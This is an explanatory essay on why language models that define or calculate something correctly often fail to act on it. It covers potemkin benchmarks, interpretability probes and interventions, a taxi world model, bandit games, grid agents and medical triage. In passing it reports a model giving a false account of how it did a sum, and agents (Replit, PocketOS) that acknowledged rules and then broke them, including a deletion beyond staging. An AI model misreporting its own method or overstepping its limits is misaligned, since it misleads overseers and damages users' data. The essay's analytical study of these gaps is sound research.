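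Their data could have provided a partial human baseline. Three psychologists judged whether each bias was present in each Reddit post, and the majority view became the correct answer. Whenever they split two to one, the minority answer would have counted as a potemkin if a model had given it, although a trained psychologist can presumably define catastrophising. If they split on a quarter of the questions, a hypothetical figure, each psychologist would be "wrong" about 8 percent of the time on average, a potemkin rate of about 0.17. The models averaged about 0.69 in this domain, their worst result for classification. Some of that is probably disagreement about what counts as a bias in a stranger's post.

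### Are defining and using equally hard?

Munakata and Yerys found that three-year-olds' answers matched how they sorted cards once the questions contained the same conflict as the cards. The potemkin benchmark does not match its definition questions to its tasks like this, and they differ in several ways that affect difficulty.

A model has probably seen many definitions of a haiku in training, and it can give one without counting anything. To complete a haiku it has to count syllables, which is awkward for a system that reads text as tokens, since tokens need not line up with syllables or sounds. "Soft" also has roughly the same vowel as "frost" and "lost" in many accents, so GPT-4o may have matched the gap to the wrong lines. (Queloz and Beckmann interpret the rhyme example differently, as the section on what it would take to say that such a system understands explains.)

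The generation tasks add conditions that have little to do with the concept. The researchers checked whether responses met those conditions, so a correct haiku that left out a required word could have counted as a failure to use the concept. In game theory, a model might have to produce a table of payoffs for three actions per player with exactly four Pareto-optimal outcomes, sometimes without repeating a number. An economist who could define Pareto optimality in seconds might still need several attempts to produce such a table.

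One of the conditions looks impossible to meet. Half of the prompts for symmetric games were supposed to require that no payoff appear twice, even across players. But in a symmetric game the players can swap places without changing the payoffs, so they must receive the same amount when they choose the same action. The program that checked the answers may have used a looser rule than the published wording. The problem affects only one concept in nine, so it can't explain the high error rate in game theory, but it shows that a model can fail a task for reasons other than misunderstanding the concept.

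Classification is the best evidence for a real gap because the questions ask for a yes or no and have no extra conditions. Correct answers are also less open to dispute in game theory than for Reddit posts, and the models still got about 21 percent of the game theory questions wrong on average after defining the concepts correctly. DeepSeek-R1, which writes reasoning text, got 9 percent wrong. This is consistent with the other models making some of their errors because they answered without working through the payoffs. But R1 did much worse than most of the others on the biases, so writing reasoning text did not solve the problem in general.

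### Newer models

The rates are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and no one seems to have repeated the 32-concept benchmark on models from late 2025 or 2026. Several studies from 2026 tested for similar failures on other tasks.

*PotARCin* (2026) gives five models puzzles in which they see a few pairs of grids, must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other, and then define that rule by writing a program. A program is clearly better than a definition in words because the researchers can run it to see exactly what the rule implies for any grid. This method also removes the advantage of a memorised textbook definition. The models often contradicted their own programs even when those programs were correct, especially when classifying examples or generating new ones.

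These mistakes show that the model doesn't consistently apply its own correct rule, but the reason may be that the rule is hard to apply. A computer can run the program on a large grid without error, while a model that judges the grid directly has to get every cell right. A programmer working by hand would sometimes make mistakes too. *PotARCin* is therefore good evidence that models are inconsistent, but weaker evidence that they are inconsistent in a way people aren't.

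*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) suggests that a model that writes a good definition may still accept a bad one. The researchers altered definitions of technical terms and asked models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, whether the new versions were correct. No model caught the problem in 69 of the altered definitions, 62 of which had some information removed. In 78 cases, both models that used reasoning text accepted a false definition that at least one other model rejected. Some of the alterations are debatable, however. The original definition of "conversational" described a system whose interaction with the user resembles a human dialogue, and the "false" version, which many people would also accept, only dropped the mention of the user and the system.

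*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) asked models to describe and then carry out strategies in markets where sellers compete by location. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30 percent of cases but acted correctly only once in 135 attempts across five conditions. GPT-5-mini did better. In one condition, it described the right strategy as often as it carried it out (both rates were 25.9 percent), and the paper concludes that the gap between describing and acting had closed.

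The paper's results list a gap of 14.8 percent for that condition, apparently the share of cases in which GPT-5-mini described the right strategy and then did something else. If so, the totals for correct descriptions and correct actions match only because the model also acted correctly in some cases where its description was wrong. Finding such a gap requires comparing the description and the action in each case, since the averages can be equal even when the two often differ.

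## What is found inside models that explain well or act badly

When GPT-4o put "soft" in a gap that needed a rhyme for "out", its answers didn't show where the mistake arose. It may never have computed which sound the line needed, or it may have computed the sound and still written a word that didn't fit. Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for this difference by recording the numbers the model computes while it produces a token, and by changing some of them to see what happens to the output.

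### Features, circuits, probes and interventions

A model processes text in layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, which every layer reads and adds to. We can think of the list as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Models seem to represent many concepts as directions in this space, and researchers call these directions features. If $h$ is the list at some token and $u$ is a direction of length 1 that stands for "Texas", the strength of the Texas feature at that token is

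$$h \cdot u$$

A model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them have to overlap. This is called superposition, and it means one feature can be slightly active just because a similar one is.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model correctly continued "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the circuit that produced this answer, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital. A more direct route from Dallas to Austin was also active.

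A probe is a simple classifier that reads information from a model's activity. To build one for the date example, researchers would record the activity on many conversations, label each by whether the user had asked for the day first, and train the classifier to predict the label. If it did well on new conversations, that would show that the activity contains the information, but not that the model uses it. A probe might find "day first" in the activity of a model that still writes "March 14", because the part of the activity the probe reads might not affect how the model writes the date.

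Researchers test whether a model uses some information by intervening, which means changing the model's internal activity and watching the output. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

The strength of an intervention affects what we can learn from it. In an experiment described by Beckmann and Queloz, Templeton and colleagues fixed Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model claimed to be the bridge. The feature can therefore affect the output, but we learn little about how much it contributes to an ordinary conversation. A good experiment also includes a random change of the same size for comparison, since any large enough disturbance will alter what a model writes.

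### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95 when asked for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word. When asked how it got that, its explanation was that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model had instead used two parallel paths.

One path estimated the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. The other path computed only the last digit. It detected that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and a feature that works like an entry in a memorised table indicated a sum ending in 5. Neither path is enough by itself, because the estimate is approximate and 85 and 105 also end in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

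In the school method, a person has to add the ones before the tens to know whether to carry. Claude estimated the size of the sum without first working out the last digit, and the carried 1 has no obvious counterpart in either path. The explanation was partly right, since the model did use the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5.

Lindsey and colleagues found the table feature for "6 plus 9" active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, at the point where the model had to predict the year. The journal began in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When they replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature affects the last digit of a sum, as its label suggests, even in text that doesn't look like arithmetic.

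The tracing method is less certain than these results suggest. It replaces part of the model with an approximate copy built from 30 million more interpretable features, so a path found in the copy is a hypothesis about the original until an intervention supports it. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist. The addition example therefore shows that a model can give a plausible but false account of how it reached an answer, but not how often this happens.

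Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests a reason for the mismatch. The model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but it had to learn to do sums "in its head" without such guidance. Training could therefore make the model good at both without making its explanations describe the method it uses.

The model's reply correctly explains how to add, and anyone who follows it will get 95, but it is a false account of what the model did. The Replit agent's claim that it had panicked may be a similar case.

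People also give mistaken reports of this kind. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers choosing the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often can't observe the causes of their choices, and give a reason that seems plausible for a choice of that sort. This is close to Anthropic's suggestion about Claude.

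The comparison has limits, because someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper can usually say correctly whether they carried the 1. A model that writes out its steps may also be better able to report them. Anthropic found that when Claude wrote out how it computed the square root of 0.64, its internal activity included the intermediate step it described. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of.

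### The taxi model and its map

Claude got the sum right but misdescribed its method. In the taxi case, a model makes mistakes, and the question is whether they show that it never learned the streets. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned rides through Manhattan into sequences of a starting point, a destination and directions such as "N" or "SW". They trained models from scratch to predict the next direction. The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The model in dispute has 1.5 billion weights and learned from 91 million random walks.

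Nearly all of the model's next moves were legal, meaning that a street led in that direction. Vafa and colleagues argue that this is weak evidence that the model has a map. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the game, will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

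They therefore set a stricter standard. Let $s$ be a route so far and $q(s)$ the state it leads to, meaning the current intersection together with the destination. $L^W(q(s))$ is the set of continuations that the real streets allow from there, and $L^m(s)$ is the set that the model treats as possible, in practice by giving each step a probability above 1 percent. The model has recovered the map if

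$$L^m(s) = L^W(q(s)) \quad \text{for every legal route } s$$

So two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should have the same possible continuations. On a test of this, which the researchers call sequence compression, the random-walk model scored only 0.50 out of 1. When they replaced three quarters of its moves with the legal move it ranked lowest, only 51 percent of its rides were valid. The map they drew from 6,400 of its rides included streets labelled northwest that ran east and streets that would have to pass over others.

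To check whether a model with a good map could produce such a drawing through a few random mistakes, Vafa and colleagues took correct routes and mislabelled moves at random, at the model's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the street map.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activity of the same model. To find a direction for each intersection, they averaged the activity over rides that had reached it and subtracted the overall average. At the best layer, these directions identified the taxi's position with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections.

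To answer Vafa and colleagues, Beckmann and colleagues also had to show that the model used the position. The probe Vafa and colleagues trained had already identified the current intersection 99 percent of the time. It was also right 91 percent of the time on a model that was trained on shortest routes and scored only 0.10 on compression.

They did this by "teleporting" the taxi. Suppose it is at intersection X, one move from its destination, and that another intersection, T, is also one move away but in a different direction. They subtracted the direction for X from the activity and added the one for T:

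$$h \leftarrow h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

If the model uses this information, it should now choose the move that leads from T to the destination. It did so in 93 percent of 200 test scenes, compared with 8 percent when they used the directions of random intersections and none when they changed nothing.

The same experiment shows that reading information from a model's activity doesn't establish that the model uses it. Beckmann and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe, which read the taxi's position with 98.1 percent accuracy, nearly as well as the averaged directions. But teleporting the taxi with the probe's directions worked at most 59 percent of the time. A probe can rely on any pattern that distinguishes the intersections, including some that have little effect on the next move. The researchers could also predict the latitude and longitude of intersections very accurately from the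 trained model's activity, but they don't claim that the model uses these coordinates. The same method accounted for about half of the variation in the coordinates even in an untrained network.

Beckmann and colleagues also looked for streets in the model's map. In 99.4 percent of cases, they could read off exactly which moves were legal at an intersection from the direction for that intersection. To test whether the model represents where the streets lead, they added the direction for one intersection, gave the model a move, and checked which other intersection became more active. The correct one came first among 4,516 candidates for 76.6 percent of streets and in the top five for 93.3 percent. The evidence for a faithful map is therefore stronger for the intersections and their exits than for where each exit leads.

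They attribute the illegal moves to superposition. The 4,516 directions mostly lie within about 244 dimensions, so many of them overlap. Normally the signal for the true intersection is strong enough that the overlap doesn't matter. When that signal weakens, leftover activity can make a different intersection more active, and the model may then choose a move that is legal there but not where the taxi is. This confusion is often harmless, because intersections with the same exits tend to have similar directions.

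The signal weakened most when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such positions made up 0.1 percent of those in rides like the ones used for training, but 5.4 percent in rides like the ones Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map. In the latter, they accounted for 57 percent of the rides that ended in an illegal move. Such errors are not random, which may be why random mislabelling didn't reproduce the distorted map.

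If a weak position signal causes the failures, strengthening it should reduce them. Beckmann and colleagues added the direction for the correct intersection after every move:

| Test | Original model | With position strengthened | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | About two thirds |
| Rides with forced detours that succeed | 63.1% | 71.9% | About a quarter |
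| Sequence compression | 0.524 | 0.691 | About a third |

This supports their explanation of the illegal moves on long rides. The support is weaker for the other two tests, where most of the shortfall remained, although a stronger or better-placed intervention might have removed more of it.

They base another argument about compression on 146 pairs of routes that led to the same intersection. The model's activity indicated the correct intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The model apparently represented both routes as ending in the same place. The failures came later, on continuations that took it into unfamiliar conditions.

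The two papers don't necessarily conflict. Vafa and colleagues define recovering the map by which continuations the model allows, and their tests are enough to show that the model fell short. Inferring that it contains no accurate map requires a further assumption, that a model with such a map would apply it reliably. Beckmann and colleagues give good reasons to reject this assumption for the random-walk model. Their own inference needs evidence that the map is in the model and not just in the probe, that the model uses it, and that the errors arise in locating the taxi. Their evidence is strong for the first two and somewhat weaker for the third.

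They also found much poorer maps in the models trained on shortest routes, where they could read at most 17 percent of intersections with 90 percent accuracy. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion may well be right for those models, which failed in similar ways. So we can't tell from illegal moves alone whether a model lacks a map or has one but tracks its position on it incorrectly.

An agent could fail as the random-walk model did if it represented a rule correctly but misidentified the situation. The PocketOS agent said it had expected its deletion to affect only staging. That would fit this explanation, but nobody has published a record of the agent's internal activity.

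### Correct computations that are outweighed

A model may also locate itself correctly and carry out a sound computation, but give the wrong answer because other components that favor that answer have a stronger effect on the output. Some of the evidence comes from syllogisms, arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are C." A syllogism's validity depends only on its form, but people are more likely to accept one if they believe its conclusion, and language models show a similar bias.

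Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, gave GPT-2 Medium, a model with 345 million weights, everything but the last letter of such arguments. They measured how strongly it preferred C to the middle term, B:

$$\delta = \log \frac{P(\text{C})}{P(\text{B})}$$

To find the components responsible, the researchers broke the argument by replacing the second B with an unrelated letter, so that C no longer followed. They then ran the model on the broken argument while copying activity from its run on the intact one, one component at a time. Components whose copied activity moved the model's preference back towards C were candidates for the circuit.

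Kim and colleagues describe the circuit's work in three stages. First, the model tends to repeat the opening premise, "All A are B", which would give the wrong answer. Other components then detect that B has occurred twice, and one of them lowers B's probability. Finally, further components carry the remaining candidate, C, to the end of the text. When Kim and colleagues disabled the circuit by replacing its activity with average values, performance fell. When they disabled all the other components of the same kind, the circuit could still do the task.

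They then used words in place of letters, with true premises ("All men are humans") or false ones ("All people are blond"). The model still needed the circuit, but additional components that encode knowledge of the world also affected the answer. Queloz and Beckmann cite this work, along with a later study by Valentino and colleagues (2026), as evidence that a model can assess the logical form correctly and have that assessment outweighed by the content. In their example, a model is less likely to approve an argument that ends "Some apples are institutions" than one that ends "All apples are fruits", although both are valid. (The pair isn't perfectly matched, since one conclusion begins with "some" and the other with "all".)

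Kim and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that the circuit's reasoning carries over to different content but does not amount to general, abstract logic. The rule "don't repeat the term that occurred twice" works for completing this syllogism, but it doesn't test validity. Applied to "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", it would also favour C, which doesn't follow. They found that the circuit worked for other valid forms on which the model was at least 60 percent accurate, but this doesn't show what it would do with invalid ones.

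*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) tested whether interventions could separate validity from plausibility. Steering the model's activations reduced the influence of content and made its formal reasoning more accurate. This would be expected if the model already had a correct assessment of validity that was too weak. But steering could also have added a tendency the model lacked, so the improvement doesn't show what the model had computed beforehand.

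In program code, every opening bracket needs a closing one, so a model that has written three opening brackets must later close all three. Queloz and Beckmann report that Rai and colleagues (2025) found models can get this wrong when unreliable components outweigh more reliable ones. Amplifying the reliable components could raise accuracy from roughly zero to nearly 100 percent.

Such a large jump doesn't require a large change inside the model. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that reliable components add 2 points to the score of the correct ending, while unreliable ones add 3 points to an ending with one bracket too few. If the model always picks the ending with the higher score, it will be wrong every time. Doubling the reliable contribution makes the scores 4 and 3, so the model will be right every time. A model can therefore have computed most of what it needs and still have an accuracy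 of zero. Similarly, in Morton and Munakata's account of card sorting, three-year-olds' memory of the new rule is too weak to override the old one.

The experiment doesn't provide an easy repair for other tasks. Researchers presumably have to check components against correct answers to know which ones are reliable. Those answers are easy to get for brackets, but would be much harder to get for a rule such as "be more careful with my files".

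### From small models to large ones

Most of this evidence comes from models that are small or narrow by current standards. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the taxi model handles only routes. Queloz and Beckmann argue that if a small network can form a sound circuit, a larger one of the same general design should be able to as well. They also mention research suggesting that larger models generalise better, for example because they have room to learn rare tasks, while a small model's capacity is taken up by common ones.

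Some direct evidence comes from larger models. Queloz and Beckmann describe a study by Feucht and colleagues (2026), which found that Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, used the same 28 neurons for ordinary addition and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month comes eight months after June, the model in effect added 8 to 6, got 14, and converted this to February. Kim and colleagues found similar patterns of suppression in models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, but individual components contributed in more complex ways as models grew. They take this as a sign that knowledge of the world interferes more in larger models.

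A larger model doesn't necessarily apply what it has learned more reliably, either. Beckmann and colleagues compared the taxi model with a narrower one, also trained on random walks, that represented each token with 384 numbers instead of 1,600. The two scored similarly on most measures of the internal map, but the narrower model mistook its location about a third as often and completed more of the rides that had detours.

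Finding one circuit also doesn't show that it is the only one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which Queloz and Beckmann cite, searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a task alone, each time discouraging the search from reusing earlier ones. It found several such sets with little overlap. A researcher who sees a familiar circuit inactive in a large model therefore can't conclude that the model is guessing, since another circuit may be doing the task.

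Long texts make it hard to trace a model's computation. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. A coding agent's context can run to many thousands of words. None of these studies traced what happens inside an agent that acknowledges a rule and then breaks it.

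## Correct analysis followed by the wrong action

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied a simpler version of this failure using a gambling problem, in which a model was asked to work out the best action in writing and then choose one. Gemma 2 27B, a Google model from 2024, usually calculated correctly which button to press, but even then it usually pressed a different one.

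### Pressing the best button so far

The problem is called a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. A player faces several buttons that each pay random amounts around a fixed average the player doesn't know. The games had 5, 10 or 20 buttons and lasted 50 presses. The button that has paid best so far is a reasonable choice, but an untried one might be better, and the player can only find out by using a press to try it.

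The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, deals with this by giving each button a score:

$$\text{UCB}_i = \bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the average payoff of button $i$ so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the player has pressed it, and $t$ is the total number of presses. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large for buttons the player has rarely pressed. The player always presses the button with the highest score.

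In an example that Schmied and colleagues print, the model had pressed blue four times and green seven times, so $t = 11$. The correct scores are:

| Button | Presses | Average payoff | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 0.49 | 1.09 | 1.58 |
| Green | 7 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 1.62 |
| Each of the others | 0 | None yet | Infinite | Infinite |

So the rule requires an untried button. The model wrote 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green. These scores are wrong but in the right order. It correctly gave the other buttons a score of infinity and wrote that it would explore them later. It then wrote that green had the highest score and chose green.

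The mistake was therefore already in the reasoning text. The model's action matched its stated conclusion, but that conclusion contradicted the scores just above it. Comparing only the last line of the reasoning with the action would not have revealed the mistake.

The researchers ran 64 games, which makes 3,200 decisions. They counted a calculation as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, even if the numbers were off. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) give the full breakdown in the conference version of the paper, as shares of all decisions:

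| | Chose the button UCB requires | Chose the best button already tried | Chose another button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 21.6% | 58.1% | 10.6% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.6% | 7.2% | 2.0% |

The calculation was right about 90 percent of the time by these figures, though the text gives 87 percent. After a correct calculation, the model chose the required button only 24 percent of the time and the best button already tried 64 percent of the time. After a wrong calculation, it chose the required button about 6 percent of the time, so its choices were related to its calculations.

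Schmied and colleagues counted a choice in the middle column only if it differed from the one UCB required. Once a player has tried every button, the best button already tried is the best of all, which is the one UCB requires. Every error in that column must therefore have happened while at least one button was still untried. If the model never tried one of the buttons in a game, nearly all of its choices in that game would count as errors. The 58 percent therefore mostly reflects one persistent reluctance to try new buttons, rather than about 1,860 separate failures to act on a calculation.

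Gemma 2 27B did almost as well as UCB when the researchers made it try every button once at the start of the game, which further supports this reading.

They also trained two smaller versions of the model, with 2 and 9 billion weights, by reinforcement learning. The models wrote reasoning text, chose buttons and received the payoffs as rewards. After training, both fell less far short of what a player would earn by always pressing the best button. With ten buttons, the 2B model tried roughly half of them, up about 12 percentage points from before training. Adding a reward for trying new buttons during training raised that share to about 70 percent.

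The 2B model also tended to choose whichever button appeared most often in its context, even when that button gave low rewards. Training cut this from 70 to 35 percent of choices when the button appeared up to ten times, but helped less when it appeared many more times. The untrained 27B model mostly avoided this.

Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the gap between knowing and doing. But in the 2025 version, they measured that gap only in the 27B model, which they hadn't trained. The trained models explored more, but the results don't show that these models followed their own calculations more often.

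Choosing green again isn't necessarily a bad choice, either. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen et al., 2026) reports that agents trained to imitate UCB outperformed it by sticking more to buttons that had already given high rewards. In the 20-button games, the larger Gemma models also lost less than UCB, though Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the games being too short. But the researchers had told the model to follow UCB, so choosing green still went against their instructions.

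### Different names for the gap

Schmied and colleagues call this a knowing-doing gap. *PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for small agents that correctly identify the part of a scientific paper that probably contains an answer, but then search elsewhere. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) uses the term "faithfulness gap" as it examines whether agents in a poker simulator act on their stated reasoning. Other papers refer to a belief-action gap or a knowledge-action gap.

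These are all describe-use gaps in a loose sense, but "knowing" means different things in different papers. It may be a calculation the model wrote just before acting, its answer to a separate question, or information that a probe reads from its activity. A probe's reading isn't a description, because the model may never have put that information into words. The sizes of the gaps therefore can't be compared directly across papers.

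### A key, a door and three walls

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model from 2025, moved through a small grid written out as text. It had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach the goal. At each step, the model was shown the whole grid and whether it had the key, but none of its earlier moves. It wrote out its reasoning, then moved left, right, up or down. It made 3,194 decisions in 200 runs. For comparison, the researchers also forced the model to choose a move before writing any reasoning.

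The researchers wanted to separate two kinds of mistake. A model might be wrong about where it is, or it might make a move that doesn't fit its own view of the situation and its preferences. They used probes to estimate the probability the model assigns to each possible state (its position, whether it has the key, and whether the door is open). They inferred its preferences from its moves, giving a higher value to the states it tended to move towards.

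The belief-action gap is the value the model gives up by not making the best move according to these estimates:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat{q}}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat{q}}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

Here $\hat{q}$ is the estimated probability of each state $s$, $T(s,a)$ is the state that move $a$ leads to from $s$, and $g$ is the inferred value of a state. The first term is the expected value of the best move, and the second is the expected value of the move the model made.

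In an invented example, the probes indicate a 70 percent chance that the model takes itself to be in cell 1 and a 30 percent chance of cell 2. Moving right is worth 2 from cell 1 and nothing from cell 2, while moving up is worth 1 from either. Moving right is therefore worth 1.4 on average, so a model that moves up has a gap of 0.4. A model that moves right has no gap, even if it is in cell 2 and earns nothing.

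The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The probe results suggest that this was not because the model had worked out its position more precisely. On states not used to train the probes, they identified the exact position 34.8 percent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 percent afterwards, compared with about 2.6 percent for guessing. However, the probes may have missed information that the model still had, since they read only the last three tokens of the reasoning, where the model's activity may have had more to do with the coming move than with its position.

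The inferred preferences are a bigger problem. On new states, they predicted 29.2 percent of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2 percent afterwards, compared with 25 percent for picking one of the four moves at random. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the preferences separately for the two conditions, so the two gaps may not be on the same scale. Halving every value in $g$ would halve the gap without changing the model's moves or the best moves.

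Since the preferences are inferred from the model's own moves, a small gap doesn't mean the model is doing well. A model that always walked away from the key would appear to prefer being far from it, and might have almost no gap. All the runs behind these figures used a single grid layout, so we don't know whether other mazes would give similar results. Within this setting, the fall looks fairly robust, since it also appeared on states the probes hadn't seen (from 0.316 to 0.199) and when the researchers changed how sharply the inferred preferences favoured the best move.

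In three decisions, the model moved into a wall. When the researchers showed it the same grid again and asked about the direction it had chosen, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. These are the paper's most striking examples, and they don't depend on probes or inferred preferences.

These three cases are illustrations and don't show how often this happens. The question was also easier than the decision. "Is there a wall to the left?" points the model to the wall, much as the simple card-sorting questions pointed the three-year-olds to the feature that mattered. To choose a move, the model also has to consider the key, the door and the route. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that a separate question may bring out information the model hadn't used in its decision.

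The researchers have somewhat better evidence from a smaller set of decisions. At many points in the reasoning, they checked which move the model currently favoured and asked it six questions about the walls on each side, the key and the door. In 161 cases, the model switched from favouring a best move to favouring a worse one. In 66 of these, or about 41 percent, it answered all six questions correctly throughout, so the switch came with no detectable mistake about its immediate surroundings. But a model can know where the nearest walls are and still plan a bad route, so some of these may be ordinary planning errors.

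### Dangers that a probe detected and the answers missed

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen 2.5 7B, a 2024 Alibaba model, could tell which patients needed urgent care. They gave it 400 short medical cases, 144 of which contained a danger, such as a severe allergic reaction or a harmful combination of drugs. The model's answers caught 65 of these dangers (45.1 percent). A probe trained on the model's activity separated dangerous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2 percent. Basu and colleagues describe the 53-point difference between these figures as a gap between what the model knows and what it does.

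But these figures measure different things. The 45.1 percent is the sensitivity, the share of dangerous cases that the model flagged. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the probe gives a higher danger score to a randomly chosen dangerous case than to a randomly chosen harmless one:

$$\text{sensitivity} = P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{dangerous})$$

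$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{score of dangerous case} > \text{score of harmless case})$$

Sensitivity depends on how high a score must be before someone raises the alarm, while AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Imagine a nurse who ranks all 144 dangerous cases above all the harmless ones, but calls a doctor only for the top case. The nurse's AUROC is 100 percent, but the sensitivity is less than 1 percent, entirely because the nurse is so reluctant to call a doctor. A nurse who called a doctor for every case would have a sensitivity of 100 percent, even without being able to tell the cases apart.

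A fairer comparison would use the same measure for the probe and the model's answers, such as the share of all 400 cases each got right. The probe was right about 96 percent of the time. The model's answers flagged 65 of the dangerous cases and correctly did not flag 216 of the harmless ones, so they were right about 70 percent of the time. The gap is still 26 points.

Part of that gap comes from how the researchers read the answers. They searched for phrases such as "call 911" and "call your doctor", but the model was addressing a care coordinator and often recommended contacting "the patient's healthcare provider", which wasn't on the list. With a better method of reading the answers, the sensitivity rose to 72.9 percent, or 105 of the 144 dangers. In about half of the apparent misses, the model had recommended urgent action.

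It is also unclear how much of the probe's accuracy came from detecting danger. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 dangerous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patient records. A probe that could only tell these two sources apart would be right 80 percent of the time, with an AUROC of about 83 percent. The actual probe did better, so it must have picked up something more. But it already had an AUROC of 96 percent at the first of the model's 28 layers, where the model has done little processing, so the wording of the cases may have been enough to separate dangerous from harmless.

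The probe also had an advantage over the model, because the researchers trained it on several hundred correctly labelled cases and gave the model only a general instruction to look for hazards. A better test would train and test the probe on cases from a single source, and give the model some labelled examples too.

Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed dangers by changing the models' internal activity. They used Qwen and Steerling-8B, a model designed to pass its computations through named concepts that people can adjust. The main results were:

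| Change | Missed dangers corrected | Correct warnings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off danger-related concepts in Steerling | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Switching off random concepts in Steerling | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Setting 20 danger-related features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting Qwen's activity at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| The same, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
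| Shifting Qwen's activity at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| The same, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Adjusting the relevant concepts in Steerling worked no better than adjusting random ones. Setting the features in Qwen had no effect on any answer, even at double strength. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but the change may also have been too weak to test whether the features matter.

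The last two methods shifted Qwen's activity towards its average on the dangers it had caught and away from its average on those it had missed. At high strength, this corrected more answers than it made wrong. It may work less well on new patients, because the researchers tested the shift on the same cases they had used to calculate its direction. However, if about half of the 79 misses came from how the researchers read the answers, there were fewer real errors to correct.

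The study is good evidence that these particular changes didn't reliably fix the problem. It is weaker evidence about whether the model had near-perfect knowledge that it failed to use.

### What reasoning text can repair

In the grid, reasoning seemed to bring the model's moves closer to its inferred preferences. In the ten-button games, models that chose without reasoning text tried only about 25 percent of the buttons. With reasoning text, the 2B model tried 40 percent and the two larger ones 65 percent. After reinforcement learning without reasoning text, the 2B model barely matched its untrained performance with reasoning text. Raising the reasoning limit from 256 to 512 tokens during training made the 2B model about as good as the trained 9B model.

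However, in a task this simple, a model can apparently learn to follow a rule without stating it each time. When Schmied and colleagues trained the 2B model directly on choices made by UCB, it did about as well as UCB whether or not it wrote out the calculation.

Okcu and colleagues directly tested how much the reasoning text affects the action. They showed the model a grid, followed by part of the reasoning it had written for a different decision, where it had made a different move. The model assigned a probability of 60 to 67 percent to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning, and only 13 to 17 percent to the move it had originally made in the grid shown. Reasoning text can therefore override information that is plainly visible elsewhere in the context.

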